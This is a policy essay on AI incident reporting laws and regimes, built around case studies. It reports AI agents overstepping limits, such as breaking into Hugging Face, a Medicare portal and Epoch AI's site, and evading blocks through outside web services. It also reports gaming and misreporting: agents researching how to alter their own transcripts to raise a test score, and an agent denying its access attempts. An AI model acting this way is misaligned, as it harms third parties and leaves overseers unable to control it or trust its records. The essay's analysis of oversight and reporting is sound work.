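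The American criteria for a reportable incident are narrow. California, New York and Illinois (in its SB 315) all use the same four-category definition, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). Three categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

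The main deadlines run from when the company learns of the incident, so they don't limit how long it can take to find out. Suppose a reportable event happens on 1 March, an analyst finds it in the log on 1 June, and the company's lawyers conclude on 10 June that it meets the threshold. With a 15-day deadline, the report is due on 16 June, 107 days after the event, if the period starts when the analyst finds it, or on 25 June if it starts when the lawyers reach their conclusion. The AI Act separately requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale, but a company that rarely reads its logs can go a long time without learning of an incident and still meet the reporting deadline.

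The laws also differ in how much a report must contain. According to Arnold and Llerena, the state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. Article 73 lets a provider send an incomplete first report and complete it later. The Code goes further by requiring updates at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. This resembles the staged reporting that Sidhu and colleagues propose.

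### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation of cyber capabilities broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. The dates of the attack and of OpenAI's finding come from its August 2026 technical report.

- **11 to 13 July:** the attack takes place.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the breach and says that an autonomous AI agent carried it out from start to finish.
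- **20 July:** OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible.
- **21 July:** OpenAI says so publicly.
- **August:** OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, publish reports on the incident.
- **September:** Californian officials are reported as saying that the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

OpenAI also notified EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published on 18 September 2026 by GovAI, an AI governance think tank. Under the Code, which OpenAI signed, a provider has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If OpenAI became aware of its involvement on 20 July, the deadline was 25 July. The brief does not give the date of the notice, so it does not show whether OpenAI met the deadline.

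California's conclusion is consistent with Arnold and Llerena's analysis from July. Because nobody was hurt, only the deception category could apply. They thought the breach might count as deception of OpenAI, although public accounts did not establish whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The breach also arguably happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, since the evaluation was meant to test cyber skills on set tasks, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was a materially higher catastrophic risk, because the financial damage was limited and the link to mass injury was remote.

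All of these conditions must hold, and each depends on facts that usually emerge only in an investigation. Arnold and Llerena object that, under this law, a company needs the information a report is supposed to produce before it can know whether to report. Their objection seems right. Someone at OpenAI reading the logs on 20 July could have quickly established that agents had entered another company's systems, but not whether that "demonstrates" a catastrophic risk.

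The people investigating the breach had different records. Hugging Face had enough evidence in its own systems to detect the attack and conclude that an agent was behind it, but its first announcement did not identify whose agent it was. OpenAI supplied that information four days later. METR's August report counts more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged and discusses their reasoning, so METR's investigators must have had at least part of the agents' communications and reasoning traces.

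Outsiders had much less to go on in July. Arnold and Llerena list facts that were still missing:

- how well OpenAI had secured the test environment, and what prompts and incentives the agents had
- how the models and their safeguards differed from those available to the public
- how and when OpenAI detected the breach, and how long it took to stop it
- whether there had been similar incidents before

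Most of these facts would be in the activity logs and configuration records that Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping, but the state laws gave no outsider a right to see them. GovAI found in September that the voluntary investigations still left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited. In its view, the EU's rules don't guarantee a better result, because they don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

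### The Medicare breach beside it

OpenAI's intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal happened earlier in the summer but came to light much later.

| Stage | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11 to 13 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| Victim detects it | By 16 July | Not before OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI identifies its agents' role | 20 July | By 12 August |
| Government notified | EU authorities, date not given | 10 September |
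| Public learns of it | 16 July from the victim, 21 July from OpenAI | 23 September, from the Prime Minister |

In the first case, the victim detected the attack within days, and its announcement gave OpenAI a specific event to look for. In the second, Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion, and OpenAI found it only through a general review of its models' past activity. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that good monitoring by a victim can help a provider detect an incident weeks sooner.

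OpenAI said it spent the period between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* (2026). Checking helps avoid wasting a government's time on a false alarm, but a company can send a first message before it finishes checking. If a 15-day limit had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to write by 27 August. A 72-hour limit would have required it to write by 15 August. Neither limit would have shortened the eight weeks before 12 August.

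The reporting threshold could have been a bigger obstacle than the deadline. The portal held aggregate statistics rather than patient records, and nobody was injured, so the intrusion would probably have fallen outside California's definition for much the same reasons as the Hugging Face breach.

Prime Minister Albanese objected to both the delay and OpenAI's use of a public mailbox. *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Katy Gallagher, the minister for the public service, conceded that the agency could manage the inbox better and said that it attracted hoaxes. A law that sets a deadline but names no recipient who will act on the report could also leave an urgent message waiting in a general inbox, though SB 53 and the RAISE Act at least name an office.

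On 16 September, six days after the email, OpenAI published its framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, along with six case reports. The Medicare intrusion did not appear to be among them. According to Tom's Hardware, cases affecting a third party go on a "Slow Track", on which OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. Delay has a good security rationale, since publishing a weakness before the victim has repaired it could invite further attacks. But it leaves the incidents outsiders have most reason to know about without a fixed publication date. A company can avoid much of this conflict by telling the victim immediately and the public later.

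Other providers have also been slow. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026), an opinion piece by an executive of the security vendor Mitiga, cites a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police on 18 July. Anthropic took 72 days to detect it and contacted the police in early October. Nearly all of the delay came before detection, and a deadline that starts when the company becomes aware of an event does not limit that period.

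### US federal disclosure since October 2026

No federal law generally required AI companies to report dangerous model behaviour when CNA reviewed the question in September. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors, but an alarming test result that involves no breach and has no financial effect may not have to be disclosed.

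The White House changed its position on incident reporting in October, but the law stayed the same. On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. The next day, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force declared that disclosing and remedying such incidents was a national security obligation, not a voluntary step (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The Force's statement specified no enforcement mechanism or penalties.

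The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October. It put Emil Michael, a defence under secretary, in charge of building a system for AI companies to report breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the meeting also started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. According to a White House account, the participants did not discuss new laws or rules.

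Calling the process "mandatory" overstates it, because to comply, a company needs to know what counts as an incident, whom to tell, how soon and in what form. Michael said on 4 November that the task force would set out all the laws that apply to AI companies "in the next week or two", according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* (2026). On 12 November he was still discussing reporting protocols with the companies.

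CIRCIA, a 2022 federal law, will require operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, but only once the rule implementing it takes effect. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reported on 10 November that the White House was still reviewing that rule. Other rules already require federal civilian agencies and some pipeline and rail operators to report incidents to CISA.

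The most detailed federal text, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), is voluntary. CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it on 16 October. It gives ten practices for managing incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents, and may also apply to deployers. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set, even if the incident affects nobody outside the company. A control near-miss is an occurrence that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

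These definitions are much broader than California's and would probably cover the insurer's email, since their examples include unauthorised communication with an outside party. But an action counts as instructed if an adversary directed it, for instance through malicious text hidden in a message. So the email was a control incident if an honest repair shop asked for the correspondence. It probably wasn't one if a fraudster wrote the request to manipulate the agent, although it might be a cybersecurity incident. The harness's record could look the same in both cases, so the insurer would have to investigate the sender before classifying the event.

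National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) summarises the reporting practices in three parts. Companies should notify anyone whose systems the agent compromised, including parties compromised only as a route to the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with them. They should meet any legal reporting duties, then voluntarily send details of incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA. They should also inform the public when and where the law requires it. The article predicts that courts and insurers will treat the practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct, so ignoring them could become costly even without a fine.

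The TechRadar article criticises the practices for addressing the companies that run agents but not the organisations that agents break into. That is a little harsh, given the advice on notifying victims, and Mitiga sells security services to such organisations. The article's stronger point is that the practices recommend monitoring the model, the harness, the host machine and the network, but do not name the systems that issue credentials and permissions. Those systems' logs are useful as independent records because the agent does not write them.

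NIST also plans to revise its general guidance on incident response and may update its guidance on log management, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The log guidance could cover operating data, the origin of records, and forensic evidence.

### Harms that accumulate

All of these rules start from an incident that somebody can point to. Some harm has no such starting point. Suppose the insurer uses an agent to settle claims, and the agent underpays 40,000 customers by €50 each. If the reporting threshold is €10,000 of damage per event, the insurer never has to report anything, although customers lose €2 million. Let $h_i$ be the harm from event $i$ and $\theta$ the threshold. A rule built on single events requires a report only if some $h_i \geq \theta$. A cumulative rule adds up all related events in a period $W$ and requires a report if

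$$\sum_{i \in W} h_i \geq \theta$$

Under the cumulative rule, the insurer would have to report after 200 underpaid claims, or two days at 100 claims a day. But the length of the period matters. If the agent underpaid only two customers a day and the period were 90 days, the total would peak at €9,000, below the threshold, though customers would lose €36,500 over a year. Someone also has to decide which events are related, and the records have to be kept for the whole period.

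Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, argue that the European Commission's draft guidelines on Article 73 have this weakness. In their reading, the draft assumes that one system causes an incident in one occurrence. They give several examples of harm that fits this badly:

- Pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market reacted to one another, and prices rose although nobody had agreed to raise them.
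- In the Flash Crash of 2010, automated trading systems reacted to each other and wiped out nearly a trillion dollars of market value within minutes.
- In a cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025, a state-linked group split the work into tasks that each looked innocent to the model.

The last example is the most troubling for anyone who relies on logs, because a usage log could accurately record every one of those tasks without any single entry meeting a threshold. The other two are weaker evidence against the guidelines. Fuel pricing and share trading are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 73 would not cover them however the Commission worded its guidance. The Act's definition also includes harm that a system causes "indirectly", which could cover harm that results from a chain of events, but it is unclear whether a provider must add up many small events.

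When several companies' agents contribute to a harm, each company may also see only its own part. If ten insurers' agents push up the price of car repairs by responding to one another, no single log shows the whole effect. Fernández Ashman and colleagues therefore want users, researchers and whistleblowers to have a way to file reports, which they found missing from the draft. An outsider who compares repair prices across the market might notice the pattern before any insurer does.

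The visa applications are a milder case. A busy reviewer might dismiss one incomplete form as an oddity, but 20 over two separate months suggest a fault in how the company kept its tests away from live websites. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) similarly argues for collecting near misses because, while an accident reveals one failure, many near misses can reveal which controls repeatedly come close to failing.

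### What GovAI would change

GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, government evaluators, AI companies' own announcements and companies that agents had breached, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because companies can report to regulators in confidence. Together with California's view of the Hugging Face breach, it supports the claim that the thresholds exclude important failures.

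Three of GovAI's seven recommendations would change which events reach a regulator and what evidence comes with them.

Mandatory reporting would include near misses. If a filter had stopped the insurer's email, there would have been no harm or data breach, and only a near-miss rule would have alerted anyone that the agent had disregarded the approval step. The federal practices already invite such reports but do not require them.

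**Training, evaluation and internal use.** Both the Hugging Face and Medicare cases involved systems that OpenAI was running internally. Arnold and Llerena argue that such models are often more capable than any on sale and may run with fewer safeguards, so a law that concentrates on deployed products focuses on the wrong systems.

**Data preservation.** The law would specify the data that frontier developers must keep. A reporting deadline is of little use if the logs are gone before anyone asks for them. Under a related duty in Article 73, a provider investigating an incident may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause until it has informed the authorities. This duty protects the system but does not specify which records to keep.

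Such a list might include the items that the October practices advise companies to preserve, to the extent an investigation needs them: model weights, intermediate versions of the model, test environments, network logs, and rejected actions and tool calls. The SWE-agent harness never recorded rejected calls, so a preservation rule would not have saved them. Lawmakers would therefore have to specify what companies must record as well as what they must keep.

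GovAI also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It wants more reliable ways to identify whose agent did something, which might have spared Hugging Face its days of uncertainty. Developers would have to plan how to fix failures, someone would check that they did, and the lessons would be shared with the whole industry. GovAI also suggests piloting safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection if they report early and candidly.

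### Volume, cost and confidentiality

A duty to report every near miss could produce more reports than a regulator can read. OpenAI's review of past activity covered billions of runs. If a provider handles one billion runs a month and one in a million is a near miss, it would file 1,000 reports a month. If an official spends four hours on each, the regulator would need about 25 full-time staff for this provider alone. With a slightly looser definition, under which one run in 100,000 qualifies, it would need 250.

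The numbers so far are much smaller. A TechRadar article counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent behaviour that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and estimates the true number at over 80. About half of the disclosed cases reached an outside party. Regulators could easily read 80 reports, so the objection is weak against a duty to report incidents that affect outsiders, but much stronger against a duty to report every near miss.

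Severity scores could separate near misses from routine errors, but only if companies use the same ones. NIST, NSA and CISA tell each organisation to set its own scoring and leave a common scale to future work. Until then, one company could report as a near miss what another treats as a routine error. Even the term "AI incident" had no consensus definition as of July 2025, according to Wei and Heim.

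Arnold and Llerena would reduce volume and cost by varying when reports are due. The few most severe incidents would need a fast report. For others, where urgent paperwork would distract the people containing the damage, a simple notice could come first and a fuller account later. Companies could combine less urgent events in periodic reports, with names removed. In the example above, the provider might send ten full reports and one table covering the other 990 near misses. The regulator would have much less to read but would have to trust the provider's choice of the ten.

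Cost can also discourage a company from looking for incidents. Arnold and Llerena warn that if the duty to report depends on a risk assessment, and no rule sets a minimum standard for that assessment, companies have a reason to do it badly or not at all. The same applies to logs, because a provider that reviews them carefully will find more incidents to report than a competitor that doesn't. Minimum standards for monitoring would reduce the less careful provider's advantage, but they would add to the cost that companies complain about. Michael raised a broader concern in November, warning that without a clear framework, 535 members of Congress might write rules that "could kill the industry".

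Confidentiality is harder to resolve, because the details that make a report useful can also harm the company that files it. A candid report on the insurer's email would state what failed, when the insurer found out and which safeguards did not work. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same facts. A detailed report could also reveal trade secrets, or weaknesses that other attackers could use. National Law Review therefore advises companies to consider having a lawyer direct investigations, where that would preserve legal privilege. This protects the company but may keep the most informative documents from the regulator.

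Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI. A state office with limited powers could then hold information that federal security agencies need but don't receive. The AI Act allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with countries outside the EU if they have a confidentiality agreement with them.

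On 12 November, the US task force urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, to encourage reporting. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* relays this from Bloomberg, which quoted an unnamed official. A month earlier, the task force had instead warned of unspecified consequences for companies that failed to report. This protection may well produce more candid reports, but it could also shield a company whose carelessness caused the incident. Limiting it to incidents that a company reports promptly, with the underlying logs intact, would give the regulator something in return.

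## Deliberate suppression of reports and logs

Many incidents lawfully go unreported to regulators because they don't meet legal reporting thresholds. Suppression, by contrast, is deliberate. In the simplest case, a manager deletes a record because he fears a fine, but other people also have motives to suppress records, and they can do so without deleting anything.

### Who might suppress a report

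| Party | Possible motive | Example from the insurer's case |
|---|---|---|
| The AI agent | A task or test score that depends on what the record shows | Its summary of the day leaves out the missing approval |
| The operator (the provider or deployer running it) | Fines, lawsuits, lost customers | The insurer reports "a misdirected message" six weeks late |
| An employee | A job or a bonus | The manager closes the case without telling the lawyers |
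| An outside attacker | More time before anyone notices | A fraudster posing as the repair shop floods the complaints inbox |

The effect on the regulator is that a report is missing, late, too vague to act on, or buried under false ones.

The best evidence about AI agents comes from the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had extensively researched how to change or delete their own transcripts, and that some of their prototypes worked. They did this because they mistakenly assumed that the program scoring their test would check how they had reached their answers. They were trying to get a better score rather than mislead an investigator, but an investigator would depend on the same transcripts. A deployer should therefore store the log where the agent can't write to it.

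An agent can also mislead by giving a wrong answer about what it did. NewCore, a company that sells security for agents, found that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents had tried 31 times in five days to get into apps on its employees' accounts. None of the attempts succeeded, and Grok Bot denied making them, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*. The denial may not have been deliberate, since a model can produce a plausible answer about its past actions without consulting a record of them.

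IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* notes that OpenAI and other companies often disclosed agents' escapes from test environments weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. According to a Reuters report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI officials kept the hijacking of the German wiki quiet while executives were dealing with the fallout from the Hugging Face breach. A company already dealing with one scandal has an obvious reason to delay disclosing another, though it may also be short of investigators.

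Vague disclosures are harder to judge. Irregular, an Israeli security company, ran tests in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google got onto the internet and in some cases hacked outside systems. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'* reports that Irregular's chief executive published an 11,000-word post in August 2026 that did not address the technical specifics. In November he said that someone had set up the isolation controls incorrectly. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* is more specific about at least one case. It says the company's engineers invented a company name for a test, the name matched a real website, and in a handful of runs the model tried to get into that site. This explains why the model chose that target, but not why the test had internet access at all.

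### When silence is cheaper

Suppose a company weighs only money. Let $R$ be the cost of reporting an incident, $F$ the penalty for hiding it, and $p$ the chance that the regulator finds out anyway. The company reports if

$$pF > R$$

If the penalty is $1 million and reporting costs $2 million, the probability of discovery, $p$, would have to be greater than 2 for reporting to be cheaper, which is impossible. Even if discovery were certain, the company would rather pay the $1 million penalty than report.

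This assumes that a company which stays silent never has to pay $R$. Some of the cost, such as staff time spent on the report, does disappear. But if most of it consists of repairs, compensation and lost customers, it will arrive anyway once the incident comes to light. Discovery also damages the company's reputation, because customers and regulators now know that it hides things. If $K$ is the cost of that lost trust, the company reports if

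$$p(F + R + K) > R \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{R}{F + R + K}$$

The amounts below are illustrative.

| What the company takes into account | Reporting is cheaper if the chance of discovery exceeds |
|---|---|
| Penalty of $1 million, reporting cost of $2 million | No possible value |
| The $2 million also falls due on discovery | 67% |
| Discovery costs another $5 million in lost trust | 25% |
| Lawsuits raise the $2 million to $6 million | 50% |

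Concern for reputation encourages companies to report incidents, while liability can discourage them, because a candid report gives plaintiffs the facts they need. California officials said that the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's reporting threshold, but on 17 November 2026 the state filed a complaint against OpenAI that cites the breach, the Daily Caller News Foundation reports. The complaint demands civil penalties and alleges that OpenAI misled the public. From this case, a company's lawyers could conclude that openness is safer, or that anything the company discloses will end up in a complaint.

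Having many incidents can also make reporting cheaper than silence. Suppose a company has ten incidents, each with a 10% chance of discovery, and discovery of one leads investigators to the rest. Hiding a single incident costs $0.8 million on average (10% of $8 million), less than the $2 million for reporting it. But the chance that at least one of the ten is discovered is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. If that happens, the company owes $3 million for each incident and loses another $5 million through lost trust, $35 million in all. Hiding all ten therefore costs $22.8 million on average, compared with $20 million for reporting them.

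One discovery probably leads to others, at least to some extent. After reports of rogue agents on other wikis, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own sites and found activity by OpenAI's agents, according to Willison (2026).

The model treats the company as a single decision-maker, but the insurer might gain from reporting the email while the manager responsible for the agent would lose his job over it. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) argues that a reporting system for AI has to align the incentives of everyone involved. For the insurer, that would include not punishing the person who reports the email.

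### Cruise and Tesla

Automated driving offers a well-documented precedent. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

A Cruise car's cameras recorded it dragging a pedestrian, and within a day more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate. But Cruise omitted the dragging from its report to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Staff also tried to show officials the video and expected them to notice the dragging themselves, but poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly.

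| Date | Authority | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California's Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspension of its driverless permits |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty and additional reporting duties |
| November 2024 | US Justice Department | $500,000 criminal fine |

The penalties come to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a business in which General Motors had invested more than $10 billion. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. The company stopped driverless operations nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and about a quarter of the staff lost their jobs. It's hard to say how much of this resulted from the incomplete report, because the state also considered the cars unsafe. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost and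 the competition.

Despite the penalties, it is not entirely clear whether Cruise meant to deceive anyone. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, and did not find that employees intended to mislead them. But Cruise later admitted, in an agreement with the Justice Department, to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

The car recorded the event, Cruise kept the recording, and its staff understood what it showed. Cruise's report left out information from the recording, so a better log would not have helped. A regulator could have found the omission only by comparing the report with the video.

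Carmakers must report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance to NHTSA within one or five days of learning of them. In August 2025, the agency opened an inquiry because Tesla had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the fault. The inquiry, which was not itself a finding against Tesla, was meant to establish why the reports were late and whether any were missing. If Tesla's explanation is right, the delay was accidental and not suppression, though NHTSA still received the reports late.

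### Two accounts of one agent incident

In October 2026, Trajectory Labs, a company that evaluates AI models, asked a group of agents to find the answers to ten nonexistent problems from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* puts the number of agents at 80, all based on Google's Gemini 4 Argon model. The agents were allowed to search the website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that develops the benchmark, but instead they tried to break into it and posed as Epoch's staff.

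Epoch noticed the attempts and agreed that the test could continue on a local copy of its site. The agents worked out that it was a copy and twice got back to the real site. Trajectory then blocked direct connections to Epoch, and one agent then retrieved public pages through another company's web service.

Both organisations then published accounts on the same day. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events and states that the agents accessed no private data. Neely's *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (2026) reports that Trajectory described its own failures in detail, including a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave.

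Trajectory's records could show why nobody stopped the agents sooner and what they had been told to do, which included never giving up. A reader with only Epoch's server records would know about the attacks but not the impossible task behind them. That reader probably also couldn't trace the retrieval through the outside web service to the agents, because on Epoch's side it would have looked like an ordinary visit from that service. But Epoch's records could show whether the agents had obtained anything private. Without them, a reader would have to take Trajectory's word on how little damage the agents did, even though Trajectory had lost control of them.

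The accounts are not fully independent, because the two organisations were in contact during the test. They also leave it unclear what Google did next. Punto Informatico reports that Google was informed, but not whether it improved its safeguards.

Neely argues that both sides stayed honest because each was certain the other would publish. In the formula above, $p$ was close to 1. This is plausible, but he offers no direct evidence of either organisation's thinking, and he concedes that both had reputational reasons to be open and that two reports are little evidence. The mutual check also worked only because Epoch had noticed the agents. Services Australia had not noticed the Medicare intrusion, so for 84 days there was no second party that could publish its own account alongside OpenAI's.

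Epoch proposed that evaluators should, at minimum, get informed consent before a test, actively monitor it, and report fully afterwards. The reporting standard would be the hardest of the three to enforce when the affected party doesn't know that anything happened.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour lowers the cost of reporting by legally protecting companies that report voluntarily. In the example with $5 million of lost trust, suppose it cuts the cost of a voluntary report from $2 million to $0.5 million, while a company that hides the incident still faces $8 million on discovery. Reporting is then cheaper on average than hiding the incident once the chance of discovery exceeds about 6%, instead of 25%.

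American aviation has long given individuals some protection when they report their own violations. Pilots and others can send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs so that they don't have to confide in the regulator that could punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for a violation if the person reported it within ten days, but not if the violation was deliberate or involved a crime or an accident. A similar system for AI could cover both the insurer and its manager, since each may have a separate reason to withhold reports.

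The pilots GovAI recommends and the liability limits the US task force has urged would add to some existing protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies that voluntarily share qualifying information about cyber threats, but it was due to lapse in early December 2026, according to IBTimes UK. An incident such as a misdirected email probably wouldn't count as a cyber threat under the act.

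Safe harbours address omission, delay and vagueness by operators who fear lawsuits. The main objection is that they can let a careless company avoid penalties by reporting its own failures. Conditions like those in aviation partly address this objection, but each exception also gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise against reporting. Voluntary reporting also remains patchy. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) found that relying on it in US healthcare left incidents unreported and produced data that could not be compared. The paper recommends combining voluntary reporting with mandatory reports from companies and reports from the public.

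### Whistleblower channels

Whistleblowing can expose suppression by the operator or a manager when other employees know the facts, especially in large organisations. If 20 employees know about an incident and each has an independent 2% chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one will is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or about 33%. Their decisions are probably not independent, however, because they share an employer and the same fears. At Cruise, more than 100 people knew that one of the company's cars had dragged a pedestrian, but the report still left it out.

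Leaks can also expose a pattern of incidents that a company plays down. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, Reuters reviewed more than 24 internal posts in which Meta employees described the company's Muse agent acting unprompted. In one case, the agent had apparently read private messages. Meta called the incidents isolated.

Legal protection for whistleblowers can be narrow. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and bans retaliation. But it covers employees whose work involves critical safety risks, and it mainly protects disclosures about catastrophic danger or violations of SB 53 itself. It might not have protected an employee who objected to the 84-day delay over the Medicare portal, though other whistleblower laws could apply.

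Critics of whistleblowing object that a leak can expose customers' data or repeat a false accusation. If the insurer's employee sent a journalist the forwarded email as proof, that would expose the customer's medical notes a second time. Reporting to a regulator that stores evidence securely reduces this risk. Whistleblowers also can't report what nobody noticed, such as an approval missing from an agent's summary.

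Outsiders also need a way to report incidents. The practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026 include inbound reporting channels and independent external auditors, according to National Law Review. With such a channel, a repair shop that received a stranger's bank details could tell someone at the insurer other than the manager responsible.

### Preservation duties and logs out of reach

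A duty to preserve data addresses deletion by an operator or employee. It works best when it applies before anyone knows of an incident, because a 30-day deletion schedule may already have deleted the records by the time an investigation begins. In US federal courts, a judge can let a jury presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party intended to deprive the other side of them. A company that routinely deletes everything can plausibly deny that intent. A fixed retention period would remove the need to prove it.

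The main objection to preservation duties is again privacy. They also leave the operator in control of who reads the logs. When METR investigated at OpenAI, its team worked on the company's premises for six days, and OpenAI decided which dates were in scope. METR's review did not cover earlier incidents from training or OpenAI's own investigation. When METR's second draft noted that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied a more comprehensive set of transcripts. METR says this greatly strengthened the report. A less cooperative company could have refused, and METR would have had no power to make it hand over more data.

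Logs kept by third parties address this problem because the operator cannot suppress them. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) draws on records from urlquery.net, a public service that scans web addresses for threats, so its findings did not depend on AI companies reporting anything. The researchers, from the AI research organisation Transluce and elsewhere, found that agents had been using the service to get around restrictions since at least 6 March 2026, about two months before the earliest incident then publicly known. They also found three attempts to hack public data providers, one of them an Australian government health site.

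But an outside log usually shows what happened without showing who was responsible. Cable and colleagues linked two of the three attempts to OpenAI's agents through shared targets, tactics and timing, which is good evidence but weaker than a log from OpenAI. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists the model and operator as unknown in a later case of agents searching newspaper archives. The scanning service's public records are also incomplete because users can run private scans, so Cable and colleagues could not rule out that some attacks had succeeded.

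An independent record at the insurer's mail gateway would identify the sender and reveal deletions, no matter who made them. It would cost some money and reduce privacy somewhat, and it would not ensure that anyone sends the regulator a report.

### Flooding a channel with false reports

An attacker can delay news of an incident, even one reported on time, by flooding the regulator with false reports. Suppose the regulator's staff can read 40 reports a day and normally receive 20. If an attacker adds 380 false ones and the staff read them all in random order, they will reach only about two of the 20 genuine reports that day, and the backlog will grow.

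A filter that removes 95% of the false reports and wrongly removes 5% of the genuine ones would leave 19 of each, which the staff could read in a day. If the false reports were convincing enough that half got through, 209 reports would remain in total, and the staff would reach only three or four genuine ones. The regulator also has to keep the reports that the filter removes, or the attacker could cause genuine ones to be lost permanently.

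A more reliable defence is to give providers and large deployers a verified channel with its own staff, so that false reports from strangers can't delay a notice from OpenAI or the insurer. Such a channel might also have helped Services Australia, even though nobody was attacking its public inbox.

Whistleblowers often need to stay anonymous, so their reports would remain in the public queue, where a flood of other reports would still bury them. A regulator can reserve some staff for that queue and give each anonymous reporter a code for sending further evidence, which would let it follow up promising reports without learning who sent them. Verification also doesn't stop an operator from burying one serious incident among hundreds of trivial ones. To address this, the regulator needs to read a random sample of the reports the operator ranked as minor and penalise rankings that the underlying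 logs contradict.

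## What regulators can infer from incomplete reports

Suppose the regulator has removed the false reports and read all the genuine ones. It still has only the incidents that got through every stage on the way to its inbox. The number of reports $R$ is the true number of incidents $N$ multiplied by the capture rate $C$:

$$R = N \times C$$

The regulator knows only $R$, so if it compares two companies by their reports, it can rank them the wrong way round:

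| | Incidents | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| Firm B | 200 | 20% | 40 |

Suppose firm A reports twice as many incidents as firm B but actually has half as many. Firm B may be concealing some of its incidents, or it may just have poor logs that nobody reviews. In either case, a regulator that first inspects the companies with the most reports would start with firm A, the more careful of the two.

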